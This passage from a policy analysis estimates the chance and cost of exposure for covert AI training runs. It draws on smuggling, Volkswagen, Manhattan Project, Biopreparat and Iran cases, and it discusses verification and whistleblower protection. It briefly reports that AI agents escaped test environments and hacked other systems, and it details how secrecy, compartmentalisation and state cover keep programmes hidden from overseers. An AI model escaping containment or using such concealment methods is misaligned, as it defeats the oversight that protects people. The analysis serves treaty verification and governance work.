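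A court will sentence Sun in September 2027. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that Chang had not appeared in court by October. Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026). Patel suggests that Sun, having pleaded guilty, could testify against the others, which would be an example of how the threat of prison can turn one participant in a secret against the rest.

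Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself, and they say the defendants deceived its compliance team, among others. The company told Reuters that the case had not affected its operations, but it became the subject of several investigations. Its shares fell roughly 12% in after-hours trading on the news of the indictment, Fortune (2026) reported. Prior (2026) reported in *Super Micro Stock Price Slides* that they fell 4.8% on a day in August when Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people over an alleged server-export scheme.

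Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024*, lists a grand jury subpoena and inquiries by the SEC, the Commerce Department and foreign authorities. An internal investigation found no evidence that current senior managers had known of the scheme. Shareholders have sued, claiming that a former executive must have known (Morales, 2026, *Supermicro sued by shareholders over claims Nvidia executive's wife knew*). A judge dismissed another shareholder suit for now because its claims were too vague (Law360, *Super Micro Fraud Suit Dismissed Over Vague Allegations*).

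An earlier internal investigation at Supermicro had looked at export controls. Gerut reports that it followed the abrupt resignation of the company's auditor, EY, and led Supermicro to promise in late 2024 that it would appoint a new finance chief. If the indictment is right, the scheme began around October 2023 and grew in 2025, after that investigation had ended. The prosecution came about 29 months after the alleged start. At that pace, a firm could finish a two-year covert training run before anyone was charged, but the people involved would remain at risk of prosecution for years afterward.

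### Volkswagen

Volkswagen hid a breach for longer and paid far more. From the 2009 model year, it sold diesel cars in America with software that switched on the full pollution controls only when it detected an official emissions test. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software. The deception did not become public until September 2015, some seven years after the first sales, although engineers and managers in several departments knew about it.

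Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, first found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, and published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen then gave regulators false explanations for more than a year. It finally admitted the truth because American officials made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper answer. This suggests that the power to keep a model off the market helps to expose a breach as well as to punish it.

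By 2020 the affair had cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion, about 14% of a year's revenue. That included $4.3 billion in penalties from its 2017 settlement with the US Justice Department, $2.8 billion of them criminal. The penalties came to about 2% of a year's revenue, not far from the AI Act's 3% maximum. Much of the rest went on buying back or repairing cars, compensating their owners and offsetting pollution.

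For an AI firm with $50 billion in revenue, 14% would be about $7 billion. Most covert runs would cost the firm less than that, because it would not have to buy back a defective product. Customers might not punish the firm much either. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies caught breaking environmental rules lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, with little sign of further damage to their reputations. Such violations mostly harm people who are not the company's customers, and the same would be true of an undeclared training run unless the model harmed its users.

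American courts sent two Volkswagen employees to prison. James Liang, an engineer, got 40 months, and Oliver Schmidt, a manager who had dealt with the regulators, got seven years. In Germany, Rupert Stadler, the former head of Volkswagen's Audi brand, confessed and received a suspended sentence in 2023. In 2025, a German court sentenced two former managers to prison and gave two others suspended sentences. Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive, resigned within days of the scandal becoming public. American prosecutors charged him in 2018, but Germany doesn't extradite its citizens to the United States, and ill health halted his trial in Germany.

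### Prison as a deterrent

A fine on the company falls on its shareholders, many of whom had no say in the decision and may have bought their shares after it. An executive with 0.5% of the shares would bear $7.5 million of a $1.5 billion fine, and one who had sold their shares and left would bear nothing. Fines can also be too small compared with the gain. In the earlier example of a $2 trillion company, shareholders gained $20 billion. The expected cost of a $1.5 billion fine is about $560 million even with a 37% chance of exposure, the top of the range estimated earlier from past whistleblowing cases.

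Unlike a fine, a prison sentence can't be passed on to the company or an insurer, and it is no lighter for executives of a richer firm. The threat of prison also gives subordinates a reason to refuse an order or to cooperate with prosecutors early. How much it deters executives depends on whether they expect to be imprisoned. Criminologists generally find that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity, so a 20-year maximum does little to deter them if prosecutors seldom bring a case.

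American prosecutors who settle with a company often don't charge any of its employees. Garrett (2015), in *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat*, examined 306 agreements from 2001 to 2014 in which prosecutors settled with a company instead of convicting it. They charged individual employees in only about a third of these cases, and many of those employees were not senior.

*The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) tracked all 2,206 people whom American authorities named as responsible in 788 cases of false accounting between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the proceedings, 93% had lost their jobs. Of the 2,206, 28% faced criminal charges and penalties, with prison sentences that averaged 4.3 years.

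If a covert run had a 20% chance of exposure, those rates would give a manager responsible for it a 19% chance of losing the job and about a 6% chance of facing criminal penalties. Both figures are probably too high, because the sample contains only people whom the authorities had already named, and because false accounting is itself a crime, while an undeclared run is not. A safer estimate of the chance of criminal penalties is at most 6% for executives who lie to federal officials or investors, and close to zero for those who only fail to report. Executives are more likely to lose a well-paid job than to face criminal penalties, and the job loss may be the stronger deterrent for those with valuable unvested shares.

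Personal liability can also backfire. Executives who fear prison may avoid asking what their staff are doing, which makes it harder to prove that they knew. Those who have already broken the law have more reason to hide it than to report themselves. Unclear rules make prosecution harder still, because a manager who relied on legal advice that an in-house model was exempt has a good defence against a charge of acting wilfully.

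### What new laws and investigations would change

Three proposals before the US Congress would raise these figures. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have frontier models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by 4 December 2026. Because the new regulator would be a federal agency, executives of a firm that lied to it about training could face up to five years in prison under the existing law on false statements, and up to 20 if they falsified records to mislead it.

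Beyond that, the bills would change different parts of the estimate:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its main effect would be to give executives a federal agency they must not mislead.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. A firm could not then lawfully sell a secretly trained model without showing it to the regulator, which would lower the model's value.
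- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, which should raise the exposure probability. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties. The government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow, so a covert run might break a cap and not just a reporting rule. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

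The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Nobody has accused them of hiding a training run, but the cases could settle two of the estimate's most uncertain inputs. A fine would show how much of the 3% the Commission is willing to use. The Commission would also have to address the argument, which The Next Web attributed to some lawyers in October, that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. A firm that never sells its secret model in Europe could owe up to $1.5 billion if that argument fails, but would face little more than the $30 million in state penalties if it succeeds.

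## State secrecy law and how hidden state programmes came to light

A company executive may go to prison for lying to hide a training run, whereas people in a state programme risk prosecution for revealing one. Governments also have secret budgets, influence over what courts and newspapers can disclose, and some power to keep staff in the country. Using these powers slows the work and loses talent, and past programmes suggest they are much better at keeping secrets from the public than from a rival that is looking hard.

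### What secrecy law gives a state

Classification is an official decision that disclosing certain information would harm national security. Only people with a security clearance, which the government grants after a background check, may see that information. Secret programmes are usually also divided into compartments, so even cleared staff see only the part they need. A firm can also divide up information, but it can only dismiss or sue someone who discloses it, and it can't lawfully stop anyone from reporting to the authorities.

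| | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main secrecy laws | Espionage Act of 1917; Executive Order 13526 | Official Secrets Act 1989; National Security Act 2023 | Law on Guarding State Secrets (revised 2024); Criminal Law |
| Maximum prison term for an official who leaks | 10 years per offence | 2 years | 7 years |
| Maximum penalty for helping a foreign power | Life, or death in some cases | Life | Life, or death in the gravest cases |
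| Courts | The government can withhold evidence as a state secret | Judges can hear secret evidence in closed civil hearings | Courts close trials that involve state secrets |
| Press | Courts very rarely block publication in advance | Voluntary defence notices; courts can grant injunctions | The state controls news media; internet companies must remove leaked secrets |
| Travel | Cleared staff must report foreign trips in advance | Vetted staff may have to report trips | Staff with access to secrets need approval to go abroad |

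Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, American officials can classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces for it. To classify a company's training run, the US government would therefore have to fund it, contract for it or take it over. Nuclear weapons data is an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes it secret from the moment somebody creates it, even in a private laboratory. The executive order also forbids officials to classify information to conceal a violation of law, but a person who leaks such information can't rely on that as a defence.

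Under Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989, intelligence staff commit an offence if they disclose anything about their work without permission, however harmless. Other officials and contractors commit an offence only if the disclosure is damaging. China's rules are broader. Its Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, covers documents and data that concern national security even if they are not marked secret. People who leave secret jobs in China also face limits on new employment and foreign travel for a set period.

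Governments can also hide the money. The CIA Act of 1949 lets the agency's director account for confidential spending with a signed certificate. The United States publishes its total national intelligence budget each year, $76.5 billion in the 2024 financial year, but very little about what the money buys. The $1 billion training run from the earlier example would be 1.3% of that total. Some members of Congress would normally have to know about it, though the Pentagon can limit reports on its most sensitive programmes to the senior members of a few committees.

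### Where an official can object

American intelligence staff can report an "urgent concern" under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. An inspector general has 14 days to assess the complaint, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees of Congress. In 2019, however, the acting director of national intelligence withheld for about a month a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The Act also excludes differences of opinion about policy, so an official who considers a secret training run dangerous but legal may be unable to file a protected complaint.

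The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which protects most British whistleblowers, excludes the staff of the intelligence services. They can go to an independent staff counsellor, but if they go to the press they can't argue in court that the disclosure served the public interest. The House of Lords confirmed this in the 2002 case of David Shayler, a former MI5 officer. Chinese citizens can report official misconduct to the supervisory commissions, but these work jointly with the Communist Party's disciplinary bodies and would offer little help against a programme that Party leaders had approved.

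All these channels lead only to bodies within the same state. An official who told a treaty partner about a covert run would risk prosecution for espionage in any of the three countries. A treaty would therefore have to require members to change their secrecy laws before insiders could lawfully report a government's breach to anyone who would want to stop it.

### The price of official secrecy

Vetting for an American top-secret clearance took about eight months on average in early 2025. If a government hired 300 engineers at $500,000 a year each and paid them while they waited eight months to start, it would spend $100 million on idle staff, well above the $63 million physical cost of an open run of 10^26 FLOP. It could save most of that by using people who already have clearances or by finding unclassified work for the rest. The delay is harder to avoid. If the largest open site kept doubling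 its computing power every seven months, that power would grow 2.2-fold during the wait.

Vetting also excludes many researchers, because American clearances normally require citizenship. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States. Some of the Chinese-educated researchers have since become citizens, so the loss would be smaller than these figures suggest, but a secret American project would still have a much smaller pool of candidates than an open one. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on early atomic spying, describes the same conflict between security and recruitment during the Second World War, when many of the best physicists sympathised with the Soviet Union but the American bomb programme needed them.

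Keeping researchers in separate compartments slows the research itself. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that a group of technicians at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, solved three calculation problems in nine months without knowing what the numbers were for. After the army let him tell them, they solved nine problems in three months. They had also improved their methods, so not all of the gain came from openness, and AI researchers would at least know that they were training a model. Even so, if researchers who can't compare notes waste a fifth of their computing, the project needs 1.25 times as much computing to produce an equally good model. That would raise the physical multiple for a state with its own chips and a concealed site from 1.2 to 1.5.

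### Do states keep secrets better?

A state project usually has more insiders than a firm's because it adds guards, vetting officers and budget officials, but each insider is less likely to talk because talking is a crime. In the leak formula used earlier for employees, these two effects can cancel out. The risk of exposure over two years is about 45% with 300 insiders who each have a 0.1% chance of talking per year, and also with 3,000 insiders who each have a 0.01% chance. When the individual chance is small, the risk depends almost entirely on the product of headcount, individual chance and years, which is 0.6 in both cases. State secrecy therefore lowers the risk only if the law reduces each person's chance of talking by a larger factor than the bureaucracy increases the number of insiders.

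### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 125,310 people at its peak in 1944 and about half a million in all by the end of the war. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, drew these figures from a once-secret personnel report. The total was much higher than the peak because many workers left and were replaced. Contractors building the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington state, lost about a fifth of their workers every month. The project cost $2 billion, a little under 1% of American spending on the war.

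Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime science for President Roosevelt, had guessed that the atomic bomb would cost $400 million. It cost more, and secrecy hid the overrun, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Officials turned away members of Congress who tried to look into the spending. They later briefed a small group of members, who approved the money and kept their colleagues quiet.

FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) reports that the official history counts more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorised people and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. Most of the leaks were careless talk. In 1943 several clergymen in the South preached about the energy in uranium-235, and investigators traced their sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, one wartime news report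 named a secret city, gave its location and identified Robert Oppenheimer as its director. Few readers could have put such fragments together, and most of the project's workers didn't know what they were making.

The official history attributes this discretion mainly to patriotism and loyalty to the troops, although security officers also warned offenders about the Espionage Act. A government breaking an AI treaty in peacetime might find it harder to rely on that kind of loyalty.

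The Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy. Soviet sources were reporting on British bomb research in 1941, before the project existed, and Stalin reportedly knew of the American project long before Harry Truman did (The Moscow Times, 2019). Historians have identified four Soviet spies at Los Alamos: Klaus Fuchs, Ted Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, spies made up less than 0.1% of the project's staff but passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two spies independently supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which the Soviet Union copied and tested in August 1949. The historian David Holloway estimates that without spying it would have needed until 1951 or 1952. The historian Michael Gordin doubts that spying saved much time, because Soviet scientists had to check everything they received.

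Los Alamos had a couple of thousand workers at most, according to Wellerstein's figures. Four spies among 2,000 people over two and a half years implies that each person had a yearly chance of about 0.0008 of disclosing the secret, which matches the upper value derived earlier from whistleblowing cases. At that rate, a project with 2,000 insiders has a 96% chance of at least one disclosure within two years. The calculation is rough, since the count includes contractors' employees but not soldiers, and some spies may never have been found. But it suggests that a laboratory can be almost certain to leak its secret even if its staff are very loyal.

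The spies themselves stayed hidden much longer. American codebreakers identified Fuchs only in 1949. They also identified Hall, but the government did not prosecute him because it couldn't use the decoded cables in court without revealing that it could read them. The FBI learned about Seborer from an informant in 1955, after he had moved to the Soviet Union, and his case stayed in classified files for decades, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Until 1995 the public knew of only two spies at Los Alamos (Klehr and Haynes, 2019, *Project SOLO and the Seborers*).

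### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded the weapons programme that the convention banned. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, which the Soviet leadership set up in 1973–74 and presented as a civilian biotechnology enterprise. Davis (1999) estimates in *Nuclear blindness* that Biopreparat had 52 sites and at least 50,000 staff at its height, with perhaps another 15,000 people in the defence ministry's own facilities. Other estimates of Biopreparat's staff are nearer 30,000 to 40,000. Civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any site. In its first 15 years the organisation cost at least 1.5 billion roubles, which Davis considers modest compared with nuclear weapons research.

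*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that the programme had a higher classification than Soviet nuclear weapons because it was illegal under international law. Its staff needed a special clearance, and even in the military's General Staff only a few people knew about the plans to expand it. The KGB, the Soviet security service, also told the scientists that the United States was still developing biological weapons, so their country had to do the same. Some of the scientists found these briefings crude. A government hiding an AI programme could easily tell its researchers the same about a rival, and they would have little means of checking.

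The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed secret for about 15 years. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected in 1989 during a business trip to Paris. According to FAS, he revealed that the programme was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, defected in 1992, and President Yeltsin admitted that same year that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention.

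If Pasechnik was the first of 50,000 people to talk in 15 years, each person's chance of talking in a given year was about 0.0000013. This estimate is too low, because the staff took years to reach that size and many of them knew little. If only a tenth understood the programme's purpose, the figure rises to 0.000013, which is still about sixty times lower than at Los Alamos. Closed borders and a powerful secret police probably explain much of the difference.

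Western governments also made the secret easier to keep. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the dispute about the cause lasted for years. Davis describes how Western governments closed intelligence desks and cut budgets for biological threats, and thinks they were preoccupied with nuclear weapons. A rival would probably pay far more attention to a covert AI programme.

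| Secret | Kept from | For how long | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | American public and most of Congress | About three years | The US government announced it in August 1945 |
| Manhattan Project | Germany and Japan | Until August 1945 | The same announcement |
| Manhattan Project | Soviet government | Hardly at all | Spies inside the project |
| Biopreparat's true scale | Western governments | About 15 years | Pasechnik's defection in 1989 |
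| Biopreparat's purpose | The wider public | About 18 years | Alibekov's defection and Yeltsin's admission in 1992 |

Like the exposed secrets that Grimes studied, these cases don't show how often secrecy succeeds, but they do show that an estimate has to specify whom the secret is kept from. For a treaty breach, the rival government matters most, and it may find out long before any newspaper reports the breach. British and American experts inspected Biopreparat sites in January 1991, but their governments kept the visit quiet.

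### Rival intelligence services

Unlike a regulator, a foreign intelligence service doesn't need legal authority to look inside a firm, and it works without the target's cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. They suggest that countries with weak services could rely on stronger ones, since the United States and China would each have strong reasons to watch the other.

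AI researchers may be unusually open to recruitment as human sources. Mulligan, a former CIA officer, writes in *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026) that many are conflicted about their work, and that some care less about which country wins than about the risk to humanity. He suggests telling them that only the United States can develop AI carefully. A Chinese officer could presumably make the opposite case to an American researcher. Mulligan also expects cameras, drones and face recognition to make secret meetings much harder, which would favour states that already watch their population closely.

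Scientists' silence can reveal a secret programme. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that there are probably thousands or tens of thousands of frontier AI researchers, so an intelligence service could notice if a few hundred of them disappeared from public view.

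Intercepted messages can identify programmes and people, but sometimes too late. The cables that exposed Fuchs were several years old when the Americans read them, and he had long since handed over the bomb design. Cyber access could be faster. An intelligence service that got into a laboratory's network might read the records of a training run while it was under way, or even copy the finished model, in which case the cheating state would have paid for a model that its rival also had.

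Satellites are best at finding large construction projects. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building a hidden uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. Their intelligence services had found the site well before the plant could operate and had watched it for years. But Scher thinks AI research is harder to spot than past weapons programmes, because only its chips and data centres leave a notable physical trace. He cites an analysis of two leading models, which found that developers had made about half of the algorithmic advances behind them with less than eight H100-equivalents of computing. Nobody could reliably find every cluster that small, though a training run on thousands of chips is much easier to find.

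Intelligence services also make mistakes. In 1999 Davis reported that United Nations inspectors had no confidence that Iraq had given up biological weapons. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its weapons years earlier. Mulligan warns that language models now help dishonest sources invent convincing reports. A state that obeys a treaty therefore still risks a false accusation, which slightly weakens its reason to obey.

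For a state, the exposure probability combines leaks with detection by a rival:

p = 1 − (1 − p_leak) × (1 − p_rival)

With an 8% chance of a leak and a 30% chance of detection by other means, the total chance of detection, p, is about 36%. Human sources should be counted in only one of these two figures. The historical range for p is very wide. If Biopreparat had an even chance of exposure by its fifteenth year, the risk over any two years was about 9%, whereas the Manhattan Project was never secret from Moscow. An American AI project, with its international workforce, would probably be more like the Manhattan Project. A Chinese one might stay secret longer, but its researchers have far more contact with foreigners than Soviet weapons scientists did.

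### Protecting whistleblowers from their own government

A treaty could also help insiders to speak. Baker and colleagues point out that ordinary secure messaging doesn't protect a person whose government may be filming the room or may have tampered with the computer. They propose that inspectors run a secure building near the laboratory and that the treaty require the state to send relevant employees there regularly. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so nobody could tell from the visits who had talked. Inside, employees could check what the state had declared about their work, using a computer whose screen neither side's representative could see.

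Agreed limits on the questions would protect legitimate secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest financial rewards and asylum to encourage reports. Scher would extend asylum to the whistleblower's family, which matters if a government can punish relatives who stay behind.

The proposal depends heavily on cooperation from the state under inspection. The state could leave the best-informed people off the list or send impostors, so inspectors would have to compare the names with publications and test whether the people sent had the knowledge their jobs required. Suppliers such as the chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud division, which each have around 100,000 employees, are too large to cover completely. Baker and colleagues also concede that a state with strict compartments and very loyal staff might get every accomplice to lie. The proposal is weakest against a site that inspectors have never heard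 of, because nobody who works there would be on the list, though the list could still include a colleague who had noticed people disappearing from an open laboratory.

### A firm under state cover

A company can get some of a state's advantages if its government helps it or chooses not to intervene. To work on a classified American contract, a company needs its own clearance, must limit the influence of foreign owners and can assign only cleared staff. The arrangement helps the company keep the work secret because employees face prison if they disclose it. American securities law also allows the head of a federal agency, acting under presidential authority, to exempt a listed company in writing from the usual bookkeeping and internal control duties for national security work. This removes much of the risk that auditors will expose the work, though it does not permit the company to defraud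 investors.

A government that sponsors a project can also supply chips, money and a site. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 already requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work and keep its secrets.

Official tolerance requires almost nothing of a government, and the case of the Chinese company DeepSeek is a possible example. In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek was developing its next major model with several thousand of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. Six people with knowledge of the matter said that smugglers had brought the chips in through data centres in countries allowed to buy them. 3,000 of these chips would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 78 days, even if they were only as fast as H100s.

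Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of sham data centres of this kind and had received no tips about them. It called such smuggling "far-fetched" but said it follows up every tip it receives, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*.

American officials feared that Chinese firms had also obtained Blackwell chips through overseas subsidiaries (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*). In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, of acquiring servers with restricted chips and using others in Thailand, probably to train its models. Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026).

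Technical evidence came in November, when Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* examined the published weights (learned parameters) of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. The analysis recovered traces of the weights' initial values and searched for the hardware that would reproduce them. Six models released since April 2026 matched Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies matched Nvidia's previous generation. Tests on real Blackwell chips confirmed the match for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3. The match identifies the hardware that generated the initial weights. Blackwell chips probably also did the training, but the match does not prove this.

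DeepSeek's case only partly resembles a covert training run, because the alleged breach concerns American export rules, not a duty to report training. The Chinese government also seems to have tolerated the alleged breach more than sponsored it, since it had been pressing DeepSeek to use domestic chips, as Tom's Hardware notes. Still, the case shows how much can be exposed even when a company's own government is friendly. Six people talked to a reporter, the chips had to pass through other countries, and the analysts in November needed no insider because the companies had published their models. Keeping a model in-house would have avoided that last risk.

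| Barrier for a firm | With a classified contract or state sponsor | With official tolerance only |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The state may supply them; imports still leave traces | The firm pays the market or grey-market price |
| Site and power | The state can keep the files secret | Ordinary records remain |
| Employees | Talking becomes a crime; vetting shrinks the pool | Ordinary contracts apply, but reporting at home is pointless |
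| Auditors and investors | The state can limit what they see or replace their money | Ordinary checks remain |
| Home regulator | It knows, or has no authority | It doesn't act |
| Foreign suppliers, courts and customers | They remain | They remain |
| Foreign intelligence | It remains, and probably takes more interest | It remains |

A government can also shield a firm from penalties abroad. The White House reportedly held off blacklisting DeepSeek in June 2026 to avoid raising tensions with China (Morales, 2026, *DeepSeek was set to be added to US Entity List*).

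A sponsored firm has about the same physical multiple as its state, which is 1.2 with the state's own chips or 1.8 with black-market ones. A tolerated firm can get below 1.8 because it doesn't have to hide its site from its own government and can use its chips to serve customers between training runs. If it pays 1.8 times the normal price for chips and the normal price for everything else, its physical multiple is 1.6. A firm that pays the same prices but has to hide from its own government has a multiple of 3.5.

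## What a state loses if its secret training is discovered

The European Commission can fine a company, but no regulator can fine a government for secretly breaking an AI treaty. What a state loses depends on how other governments respond. They may only protest, or they may bomb the data centre. An estimate of the exposure loss therefore takes each possible response in turn and adds them up:

L = sum of (r × A × t)

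For each response, r is the chance that it follows discovery, A is its cost to the state per year, and t is the number of years it lasts. For a one-time loss, such as a destroyed building, t is 1.

| Response | Who can impose it | How soon | Which states it hurts most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic protest | Any government | Days | Those that want something from the protesters |
| Cut-off of chips and equipment | The few countries that make them | Weeks to months | Those that import their chips |
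| Trade and financial sanctions | The United States, the EU or the UN Security Council | A month to several years | Middle-sized economies that depend on trade |
| End of rivals' restraint | Treaty partners with advanced AI | At once in practice | Those with fewer chips than their rivals |
| Sabotage | A few states with strong intelligence services | Days, after long preparation | Those with large sites that rivals can find |
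| Military attack | States with long-range weapons | Days to years | Those without nuclear weapons |

### Which losses to count

A state that hides a forbidden programme can be punished for hiding it, for the programme itself, or because of a wider dispute. Which of these punishments count towards L, the state's loss if discovered, depends on what it would have done instead of training in secret.

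If a state would otherwise have obeyed the treaty, its losses include punishment for both the programme and the concealment, because neither would have happened without discovery. If it would otherwise have left the treaty and trained openly, only the extra punishment for hiding counts. A war with other causes counts only to the extent that discovery made it more likely. Iran's nuclear programme is the best-documented case, and it involves punishment for the programme, punishment for concealment, and a war with other causes.

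### Protest and the finding of a violation

A protest does a state almost no harm by itself, but it starts the process that can lead to heavier penalties. In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed an unfinished uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Building Natanz in secret was arguably lawful, because Iran did not then have to declare a new plant until 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. But the inspections that followed found that Iran had breached its obligations by not declaring uranium imports and experiments going back to the early 1990s.

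The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005. The UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006, 52 months after the first exposure. The exposure of a second site, the enrichment plant near Qom, in 2009 led to new UN sanctions within nine months. A state with a record of concealment should therefore expect a faster response.

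Other states have faced milder consequences. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance and did not refer the case to the Security Council. The quantities were tiny and South Korea cooperated, but being an American ally presumably helped too. An estimator should set r separately for each state, because the punishment for the same breach depends on which state commits it.

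### Chips and equipment

The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea make most of the world's advanced chips, memory and chipmaking machines, and they could use their existing export-control laws against a violator. In May 2020 the United States barred foreign factories that used American technology from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei without a licence. The rule took full effect after 120 days. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, but by 2024 the company had recovered most of the loss.

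Cutting off a state's supply of new chips would not stop a training run in progress, because the state would keep the chips it already had, but the state would lose future growth in computing power. If the record for computing power at a single site kept doubling every seven months while the state's largest site stayed the same size, the ratio between the two would grow about elevenfold in two years.

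A state cut off from chip supplies keeps the money it would have spent, so its loss is the profit or other benefit the chips would have brought beyond their price. If a country had planned to spend $20 billion a year on chips and expected a benefit worth 25% more than it paid, a two-year cut-off would cost it $10 billion.

China has less to lose from a cut-off in chip supplies, because it is already under American export controls and has its own chip industry. It can also retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and electronics. Some foreign carmakers had to halt production as a result. That autumn China and the United States agreed to a truce and suspended some of their restrictions.

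### Trade and financial sanctions

In early 2012 the EU stopped buying Iranian oil, and Iran's banks lost access to SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments. Economists have tried to measure the damage by comparing Iran with a "synthetic Iran", a weighted average of other countries whose output had followed Iran's before 2012. *An estimation of the economic cost of recent sanctions on Iran* (2017) found that sanctions cut real output by more than 17% in 2011–14. *Who is afraid of sanctions?* used the same method and put the peak loss at 19.1%, four years after the 2012 sanctions.

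The later part of that loss is doubtful. The world oil price fell by more than half from 2014, and Iran depended more on oil than any of the natural comparison countries. Spruk (2026), in *Synthetic Control under Out-of-Span Common Shocks*, adjusted for this difference and still found a loss of about 12% in 2012–15. But the apparent loss vanished after 2016, and Spruk concludes that these comparisons can't identify a long-run effect. The 19.1% peak comes at about the time when the effects of sanctions and oil prices become hard to separate.

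A loss of 12% for four years adds up to roughly half a year's output. For a country with a yearly output of $1 trillion, that would be $480 billion, several hundred times the cost of a $1 billion training run. But few AI violators would face an oil embargo, so this is closer to a severe case than a typical one.

A different method gives a larger long-run figure. In *Identifying the Effects of Sanctions on the Iranian Economy using Newspaper Coverage*, Laudati and Pesaran (2021) used reports in six newspapers to measure how intense sanctions were. They estimated that without sanctions, Iran's economy could have grown by 4–5% a year in 1989–2020, instead of 3%. Over 30 years, that would have made it between a third and four-fifths larger. They urge caution because they could not separate the effects of sanctions from those of the corruption and mismanagement that came with them. They also cite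 research showing that Iranian exporters redirected two-thirds of the country's sanctioned non-oil exports to other countries.

Sanctions can return much faster than they were first imposed. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lifted UN sanctions, but if a participant reported a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to continue the relief, so no permanent member could protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany started this "snapback" process on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). The United States had tried to use snapback in 2020 but failed, because it had left the deal two years earlier and the other participants said it had lost the right to do so.

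Russia and China deny that the UN sanctions on Iran were validly restored. When they objected to a Security Council briefing on the sanctions committee's work, the Council voted 11–2 to go ahead, according to the UW Law Library's *UN Sanctions on Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). An AI treaty could copy the snapback rule to make sanctions more certain on paper, but the harm to the violator would still depend on whether its main trading partners applied them.

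Sanctions can also outlast the reason for them. Many foreign companies and banks stayed away from Iran even after the 2015 deal, partly because some American sanctions remained. When Iran and the United States agreed in June 2026 to stop fighting, experts quoted in Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026) warned that economic relief would have to pass a deeply divided Security Council. An estimator should therefore set t well above the time the state would need to correct its breach.

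### What Iran was punished for

Only part of Iran's loss came from concealment. The table gives a rough reading of what lay behind each response.

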